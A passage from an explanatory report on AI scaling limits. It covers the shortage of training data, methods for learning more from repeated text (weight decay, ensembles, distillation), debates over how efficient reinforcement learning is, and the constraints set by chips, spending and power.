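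Experts also can't demonstrate work better than their own. Forethought expects that improving data quality beyond this point will be harder but still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

### Video and private records

Video would delay a shortage of training data only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues counted 30 tokens for each second of video, so their estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens represents about 1.4 million years of footage. Adding all of this and the world's online images to the indexed web would make the total about four times as large. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the larger stock would last less than two years longer, even if an average video token were as useful as a text token.

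Video may be more useful for coverage, because it shows how people handle tools and how objects move, which writers rarely describe in detail. Dreamer 4's success with Minecraft recordings is some evidence that a system can learn from footage without a record of every action. The benefit for language models is less certain. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which training on an even mixture of text and another type of data helped, but they call for more work on how much learning transfers between types of data.

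Private text is plentiful too. By one estimate, social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay a shortage by roughly a year and a half. But training on people's messages would be a serious breach of privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text on average, and rival companies control different parts of it.

Company records could be more valuable, since they show how people do their jobs. But they are hard to obtain because many companies depend on knowledge their competitors don't have. Forethought says AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests that a company could let a developer train a version of a model that only that company may use. Such a model would learn more slowly than one trained on records from many firms, and the company would still have to trust the developer to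 keep its data separate.

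## How much more can be learned from the same data?

Kim and colleagues estimate that each year web text grows by about 3% while pre-training compute quadruples, so they expect data to become the scarcer resource. Developers who run short of text can still use more compute on the text they have, most simply by training on it again.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some of which made as many as 1,500 passes over their data. The first few repeats were almost as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. Later passes taught the models less and less. A formula fitted to the runs converts repeated text into "effective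 data", the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. If a developer has 100 billion unique tokens, four passes (R = 3) process 400 billion tokens and are worth about 372 billion fresh ones. Sixteen passes are worth about 1,050 billion, forty are worth about 1,490 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 1,600 billion. The last 24 of those forty passes use one and a half times as much compute as the first 16 but add less than half as much effective data.

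Other kinds of text can also help make up for a shortage of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

### Overfitting and how to prevent it

The formula overestimates the benefit of long runs because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. Too many passes cause overfitting, in which a model keeps getting better at predicting its training text but gets worse at predicting new text. Suppose the training text mentions one cat, named Biscuit. On the first pass, a model might learn that a pet's name often follows words like "a cat named". By the fiftieth, it may give nearly all the probability to "Biscuit", which lowers the loss on the training text but raises it on sentences about other cats. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring loss on text kept out of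 training, and all the losses below are measured this way.

Kim and colleagues had this problem when they trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes over the data, and larger models hardly helped. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could get this way was 3.75.

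The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it, so a detail that appears in one document tends to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the larger models was 3.2, with eight passes over the data. After this change, bigger models were reliably better again. The standard recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much data to match the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

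Strong weight decay also helped an ordinary language model catch up with a diffusion model, which fills in tokens hidden at random positions instead of predicting text from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had argued that diffusion models get more out of repeated data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced that advantage on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

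Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized phrases. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data, but it uses roughly twice the compute per step.

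The batch size matters more. A batch is the set of passages a model reads before each adjustment of its parameters. Developers like large batches because many processors can work on them at once. But Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that small batches were better for repeated data, probably because adjustments based on fewer passages are noisier, which makes memorizing harder. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens, reducing the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Dividing the documents into new passages before each pass and changing how the model stored its vocabulary lowered the loss further, to 2.946, and made 32 passes worthwhile. For Min's smallest model, with 153 million parameters, the best number of passes was 240.

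Better regularization and smaller models delay overfitting, so Muennighoff's constant of 15 describes one training recipe rather than a fixed property of text.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues' second improvement was to train several models on the same text and average their scores for each possible next token. Each model in the ensemble starts from different random parameters and is trained on the text in a different order, so the models learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes. Averaging cancels some of these mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than Kim and colleagues estimated a single model of unlimited size would.

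Ensembles did better when their members were trained with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model, even though each member overfitted more. The largest ensemble tested, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much data. The 5.17-fold saving is an estimate for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

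An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one of its members, which would be a serious problem for a company with millions of users. Distillation removes most of this cost. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept about 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model.

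When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the extra text, a student model of the same design outperformed it and roughly matched the estimated limit for single models. The student also trained on the real text, so this result does not necessarily contradict findings of model collapse.

The largest saving came from adding a skill to an existing model. Kim and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, from a collection of 73 billion. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the results were:

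| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the run on all 73 billion tokens kept the original batch size, and smaller batches produced much of the single model's improvement. A fairer test would use the better settings in both cases. Still, the compute needed looks manageable. One pass by all eight models takes as much compute as training one model on 32 billion tokens, so the ensemble would use more compute than the full run only after more than two passes. This is also the case most relevant to Patel's complaint that models need too much data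 for each new skill.

### Cheaper ensembles and the slowrun contest

Researchers now compete on this problem in *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public benchmark that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens of web pages, puts no limit on compute or time, and ranks entries by their loss. In March 2026, Q Labs (2026) reported in a post of the same name that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, totaling 18 billion parameters, had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

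Training every member from scratch is wasteful, because each one has to learn the same basic grammar again. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead collected most members from the same training run. They started each cycle of two passes through the data with a high learning rate, which moved the parameters a long way, then lowered the rate until the model settled and saved a copy. The next cycle moved the parameters somewhere else. After some initial cycles, they also trained each new copy to match the previous copy's probabilities. They then used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. Some copies that did poorly on their own got a large weight because they were right where the others were wrong.

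The comparison ensemble, eight models trained separately for a total of 256 passes, reached a loss of 3.048. The new method reached that loss after about 56 passes. At 256 passes its loss was 3.003, which Mandal and colleagues count as a twelvefold saving in data over the contest's baseline. Extending training to 960 passes lowered the loss to 2.987 and raised the saving to 12.9-fold. The 256-pass result came from averaging 128 copies, though 16 did nearly as well. Mandal and colleagues did not distill the copies into one model.

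Training with more compute can produce a worse model. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show that with an earlier recipe at 100 million tokens, loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose as compute increased. This happened partly because the recipe used the same weight decay and learning rate for every run. The team tuned those settings on 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes over the data, then fitted rules to predict the best settings for larger runs. By their rule, doubling the number of passes calls for about 1.6 times the weight decay, while doubling the data calls for a little over half the weight decay. Using these rules and ensembles, they reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

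Kim and colleagues tuned many small models individually. The rules matter because developers can't afford that kind of trial and error on a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Starting with artificial data

Another idea is to train a model on artificial patterns before training it on language. The patterns might be long strings of nested brackets, or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. They contain no facts, but a computer can produce unlimited amounts of them, and a model might learn from them to track nested structure or infer a rule from context.

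In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found less benefit than earlier work had reported. They first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, from training on the grids. When they then changed the random starting values of the parameters, both models improved, but the one that had not been trained on the grids improved more, which closed the gap.

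They also tested whether training on artificial data was a better use of compute than repeating real text. With 100 million tokens of real text and a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, they used 1%, 5% or 10% of the budget on artificial data and the rest on repeated passes over the text. Every split led to a higher loss than using the whole budget on real text. Models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once language training began. Mixing artificial data in throughout training prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' language.

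Adding the artificial training to the normal budget helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

### Do the savings last as datasets grow?

That last result is a reason for caution about all the experiments on small datasets. The slowrun contest uses 100 million tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion, or 360,000 times as many. Even Min's largest collection had only 3 billion tokens. The largest model trained from scratch in these recent experiments had 1.8 billion parameters, while Patel puts frontier models at about five trillion.

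Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens to see whether the saving would last. It stayed above fivefold at all four sizes they tested, and their fitted curves predict that it would remain about the same with much more data.

This prediction depends on several layers of estimates. The estimated loss of an infinitely large single model, 3.43, is the level at which a curve fitted to the losses of models of four sizes flattens out. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest model, and that somebody could find good settings for every larger one. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only four points, so it would fit almost any smooth trend well. In this case the risk is small, because the curve already gives about 3.47 for the largest model trained.

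The 5.17-fold saving estimated for the full method is less certain than the 3.75-fold saving from the five-model ensemble, which did not depend on estimating a limit. For the full method, the researchers fitted curves to ensembles with up to five members to estimate the loss of an infinite ensemble at each model size. They then fitted another curve to those estimates, which gave a limit of 3.17 for the loss with infinitely large members. To predict what would happen with more data, they fitted a third curve to limits estimated in this way. An error at any stage carries over into the next.

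The third set of curves doesn't show how large the saving would be at frontier scale. All the recipes had nearly the same data exponent, about 0.235, and their estimated loss floors ranged from 1.89 to 1.96. If the exponent held up to 10 trillion tokens, the difference in loss between the standard recipe and the full method would shrink from 0.58 to about 0.05, which is less than the 0.07 spread in the estimated floors. The measurements are therefore compatible with a lasting fivefold saving, a much larger one, or none.

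The benefit of better regularization seems more likely to hold at large scale than any exact number. Overfitting depends on how large the model is relative to its data and how often it is trained on the same text, and both can be as extreme at large scale as at small scale. But a frontier developer that makes only two or three passes over its text has little overfitting to prevent, so it would gain little from better regularization until data became much scarcer.

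### What the savings cost in compute and time

The first savings in data take the least compute. The table compares each method's compute with that of a compute-optimal model trained once on the same text, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. The slowrun figures are minimums because the slowrun model runs some layers several times, which the rule doesn't count.

| Method | Different tokens | Saving in data | Compute, as a multiple |
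|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes, Muennighoff and colleagues | 44 billion | about 3.7-fold | 16 |
| One large model with strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 2.1-fold | 1,100 |
| Ensemble of five, Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 3.75-fold | 11,000 |
| Saved copies, 256 passes, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 12-fold | 92,000 |
| Saved copies, 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 12.9-fold | 350,000 |

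The savings are measured against different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. For example, Kim's standard recipe already repeated its data, so the savings in Kim's two rows are in addition to any gain from repetition. But within the slowrun experiment, almost quadrupling the compute raised the saving only from 12 to 12.9.

Ensembles are a poor use of compute until a developer has a great deal of it. In one of Mandal and colleagues' tests, a single model trained for four passes had a loss of 3.365, while four models trained for one pass each averaged 3.687. Baron and colleagues estimate that adding a second model becomes worthwhile when the compute budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. That is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 7 × 10²⁸ for 10 trillion, which is 7,000 times a modern pre-training budget of around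 10²⁵. This estimate comes from datasets of no more than 400 million tokens, so it may be far off for 10 trillion. But it suggests that, for some years, frontier developers would do better to spend their compute on larger models and a few more passes.

Training time could become a limit before compute does. Small batches require many more adjustments to the model, and each one has to wait for the last. Min's example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Extrapolated from much smaller runs, the best recipe would make about 214 passes over the data and 340 million adjustments. At an optimistic 2.1 seconds per adjustment, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Some companies already own many times that number, but splitting the model over eight times as many processors would make training at most 3.75 times faster in Min's projection, so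 it would still take at least six years. Larger batches would shorten the run but lose part of the gain in data efficiency.

Min's results include some good news for smaller laboratories. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a large batch on 64 processors when the deadline was tight, but a small batch on only 16 processors gave a lower loss when training could take four times as long.

### Compared with the human gap

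Even the largest of these savings is small compared with the gap between models and people. If a 12.9-fold saving held for frontier models, they would still use about 3,900 to 39,000 times as much language data as a person, down from 50,000 to 500,000 times. The slowrun systems train on about half the language that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, and the best of them answered only 49.5% of easy multiple-choice science questions correctly.

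A smaller saving could still matter to developers. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving on top of ordinary repetition would postpone a shortage by a little under two years. Researchers achieved most of that saving with weight decay and model averaging, both decades old. Developers had little reason to use these methods heavily on language models while fresh text was plentiful, so researchers may not have found the best methods yet.

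## Does reinforcement learning waste compute?

Developers who run short of text can also use compute for reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers instead of more human writing. OpenAI used it to train o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and other developers soon followed. Critics accept that the method works but argue that a model learns very little from it for the compute it uses.

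### How a model learns from checked answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. At each training step, the model gets 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A checker scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. It can't identify which step of a failed attempt was wrong, so it makes the correct steps less likely too.

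This works poorly when the model almost never succeeds. If all 16 attempts fail, none of them is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it will write about 100 million tokens for every correct answer. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Khatri and colleagues therefore discard any problem on which all the attempts get the same score.

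### How much information one attempt provides

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the information available from RL and from pre-training. Its author, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord, measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In pre-training, the model sees the correct token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training.

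In RL, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The model may have to write over 10,000 tokens to get that result. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics exam, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Longer tasks need more tokens for each result. Ord guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

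| Type of training | Bits per result | Tokens per result | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, after the early stages | about 3 | 1 | 3 |
| RL, 50% success | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL, 1% success | 0.08 | 10,000 | 0.000008 |
| RL on long tasks, 50% success | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

By these figures, pre-training provides 30,000 times as much information per token as RL with 10,000-token attempts, even at the best success rate. Ord estimates the overall loss of efficiency at 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold, depending on the length of the attempts.

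The formula gives the same result for a 99% success rate as for a 1% success rate. RL is therefore also an inefficient way to remove a model's last few mistakes, which is a problem if Eden is right that most of the value in automation requires very high reliability.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also notes that a checker could provide more than one bit by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them.

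### Why a few bits can be enough

Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord says that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum rarely is. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this difference to explain how RL can still work. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict every token, including many that don't affect whether it can do a given job, so most of the adjustments are noise for that job. RL makes far fewer distinctions, but they all concern whether the model succeeds.

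The essay says that RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps. It also says that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. If so, the amount of feedback can't be what matters most. But the essay cites no experiment for this comparison and calls its own explanation speculative.

Reinforcement learning certainly provides little information. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 512 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. At most one bit per attempt, ten steps provide up to 81,920 bits, or about 10 kilobytes, and the full run of 200 steps provided at most 205 kilobytes. That was enough to improve the models' mathematics. But the attempts in ten steps can total up to 1.3 billion tokens, so a run with few steps can still use a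 lot of compute.

The essay accepts that RL can't supply enough information for a model to learn a language from scratch. RL works on language models because pre-training has already brought them close to the right behaviour. For harder tasks, developers add mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples similar to the work it will later practise, until it succeeds often enough for RL to begin. So developers who use RL still need expert demonstrations or similar data.

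### What Ord read from OpenAI's charts

A second study, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimates the returns to RL from results OpenAI published. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed the model's AIME scores in two charts, one for RL compute and one for inference compute, each covering a hundredfold increase. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with the increase in inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with the increase in RL compute.

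The RL line was therefore about half as steep. Each step along the axis is a tenfold increase in compute, so a line half as steep takes twice as many tenfold increases to reach the same height. Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

He checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, which showed AIME scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. He also compared how many tokens o1 and o3 needed to get the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens, which is roughly the saving his rule predicts.

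To compare RL with pre-training, Ord started from the hundredfold increases in compute that separated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Two earlier estimates, one from board games, suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord then doubled the number of tenfold steps from three to six, which gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for an improvement the size of one GPT generation.

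Ord thinks RL was nevertheless good value at first, because developers started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Another millionfold increase from there would require a million data centres the size of the one used for Grok 4, which held 200,000 processors.

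Ord expected one or two more improvements from another 10 or 100 times as much RL. The original web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, allowed for only another tenfold increase. In February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He thought developers could still increase RL tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, then tenfold again. After that, he expected added compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, unless somebody found a new way to use it.

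### How much the estimate depends on a few charts

Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on two training curves and two comparisons between models, all from OpenAI. Both curves show AIME scores. OpenAI left the compute figures off its original chart, though a later version gave relative ones. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5. Ord pointed out that a tenfold increase would fit his rule.

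The exact number is also sensitive to small differences. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL compute at the rate in the first chart, and about 7,400 times at the rate in the second. Both are close enough to 10,000 for a rule of thumb, but any error is larger in the millionfold estimate. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, that estimate would fall from a million to about 32,000.

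The information argument also doesn't explain why the RL line is less steep. If RL always provided a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training, it would need 10,000 times the compute at every level of performance. On a logarithmic chart, that moves the line sideways without changing its slope. The slope would fall only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which could happen if attempts got longer. For example, if their length grew in proportion to the number of attempts so far, a hundred times the compute would allow only ten times as many attempts. In that case, a developer who could keep attempts short would get a steeper line.

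Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL compute, but finds the 10,000-fold figure hard to rely on. It argues that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully in o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost. It also cites results from Khatri and colleagues, in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Applied to Ord's charts, an improvement that large would reduce the 10,000-fold requirement to less than a hundredfold. This is only an illustration, because Khatri and colleagues' runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

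### What controlled experiments found

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study RL, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of held-out problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Returns shrink rapidly near the ceiling. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid.

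But the ceiling depends on the method. The processors that generate attempts and those that adjust the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula used to adjust the model also raised the ceiling a lot. Other changes, such as keeping processors from waiting for one another, mainly helped the model approach its ceiling sooner.

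The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 processor hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that developers can forecast the returns to RL on one kind of problem. The curve eventually levels off, however, so the result does not show that the returns are large.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an S-curve or a straight line on a logarithmic chart predicted results better. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A model trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

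Returns can also look smooth or erratic depending on how performance is measured. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average scores were hard to extrapolate. The team then compared the agents in pairs, counted the higher score on the same level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about four times out of five.

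Their formulas made good predictions for runs with up to a hundred times more compute, and the largest run set a record on Craftax. But the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute. The team links this to interference, in which learning one skill makes it harder to learn another, and argues that there may be no scaling law that holds for every RL environment. The networks were small and learned from scratch, so we can't infer the slope for a language model from these results.

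### Does longer reasoning stay expensive?

Even if RL improves, a user may have to pay for much of the gain each time the model runs. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably developed from it. With the same number of tokens, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but an answer with 30 times the tokens costs about 30 times as much to produce.

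Epoch AI replies that this cost is temporary. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach them to reason more briefly, and buy better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

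At that rate, the thousandfold increase in inference that Ord associates with one GPT-sized step would be available at the original price in a little over four years. That is slower than the pace of recent releases, but the barrier is not permanent. Epoch AI adds that costs may not keep falling this fast, because very small models may never handle complex work well. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the measurements may overstate how far costs have fallen.

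The comparison with inference also leaves out the new abilities that RL can add. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models complete some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, a developer can't save training compute by having the earlier model reason for longer.

### Gains in 2026 and transfer to other tasks

Companies continued to report steady gains from RL in 2026. Meta said in April that its Muse Spark model improved in a straight line on a logarithmic chart as it trained for more steps. The model became more likely to succeed in a single attempt and at least once in 16 attempts, and its accuracy also rose on tasks kept out of training. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reported "long, log-linear performance improvement" from the company's RL recipe.

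These reports are evidence against the idea that RL had already stopped working, but they are also consistent with Ord's argument. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by a fixed factor. Ord expected that, and the dispute is over the size of the factor. Meta also measured training in steps, which could understate the growth in compute if later attempts were longer. Ord expected little slowing before 2027, so results from 2026 can't yet confirm or refute his forecast.

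Ord's larger worry was that RL would make models very good at the tasks developers chose to train on and improve little else. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects at once, so progress on one test used to be a reasonable sign of progress on other tasks. By contrast, DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn.

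Cheng and colleagues tested this by using RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming but did not make it better at everything. Training on worked solutions usually caused wider losses than RL did.

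They also counted how many problems each model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. This number often fell after RL, especially in mathematics, even though the model became more likely to succeed on its first attempt. For example, a model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If RL makes the necessary approach a hundred times rarer, that chance falls to 1%. The model's overall first-attempt score would still rise if RL also raised its success rate on easier problems from 30% to 90%.

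The result was different on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training only on mathematics raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so the training transferred to a task it did not include.

The team compared the methods each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The original Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question, and the RL model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions directly, while the RL model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

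The original model might also have used the faster search if the team had sampled thousands of answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing methods could produce both the gains and the losses, even if it learns no new ones. If RL mostly does this, whether practice in one field helps in another depends on which methods the two fields share. A developer would then need separate practice tasks for work that needs different methods, and the cost of RL would grow with the range of jobs a model has to do.

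## Can growth in compute and efficiency sustain progress?

Developers can offset shrinking returns by getting more compute or by using it more efficiently. Researchers combine the two in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whatever the cause. If a new method matches an old model's score with a third of the compute, the same physical compute provides three times as much effective compute as before.

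Annual growth in effective compute is the product of growth in training compute and growth in efficiency. If the compute in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve 10-fold a year to keep the same pace. With efficiency still improving 3-fold, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take about 3.1 years instead of 1.7.

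These numbers are realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year and that efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* treats combined growth of 10-fold a year as a low estimate.

Efficiency gains alone could sustain a lot of progress. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a baseline of half an efficiency doubling a year, similar to the historical improvement in computer chips. A 3-fold gain each year is about 1.6 doublings. With Hoffmann's constants, halving the reducible loss takes 91 times the compute. If physical compute stopped growing, efficiency gains would take about four years to make up that increase at the faster rate and 13 at the slower one.

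### Chips, money and power

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in these runs. Stanford HAI reports that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 processors at the end of 2025.

The compute used in the largest training run can grow faster than the total supply for a while because it is such a small share of that supply. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, all 17.1 million could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, enough for about 600 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. At current growth rates, the largest run would need the whole stock in about 15 years. But rival companies own these chips and use many of them to serve customers, so any one developer would run short much sooner.

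Spending is rising quickly, but not as quickly as compute. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach counted another $500 billion in commitments to AI processors from the largest cloud companies, which took the industry's total past a trillion dollars. Tom's Hardware (2026) later reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than in 2025. Each dollar would have to buy almost twice as much compute as the year before for purchases of compute to grow 3.3-fold on a budget that grows 1.77-fold.

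Power is a harder limit. Stanford HAI reports that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth each drew over 100 megawatts during training, and that leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. If training compute grew 5-fold a year for four more years while chips kept improving at that rate, a run of the same length would need about 25 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. Training for longer would reduce the power needed, but leading runs already last over 100 days, and a model that takes several years to train may be out of date when it is finished.

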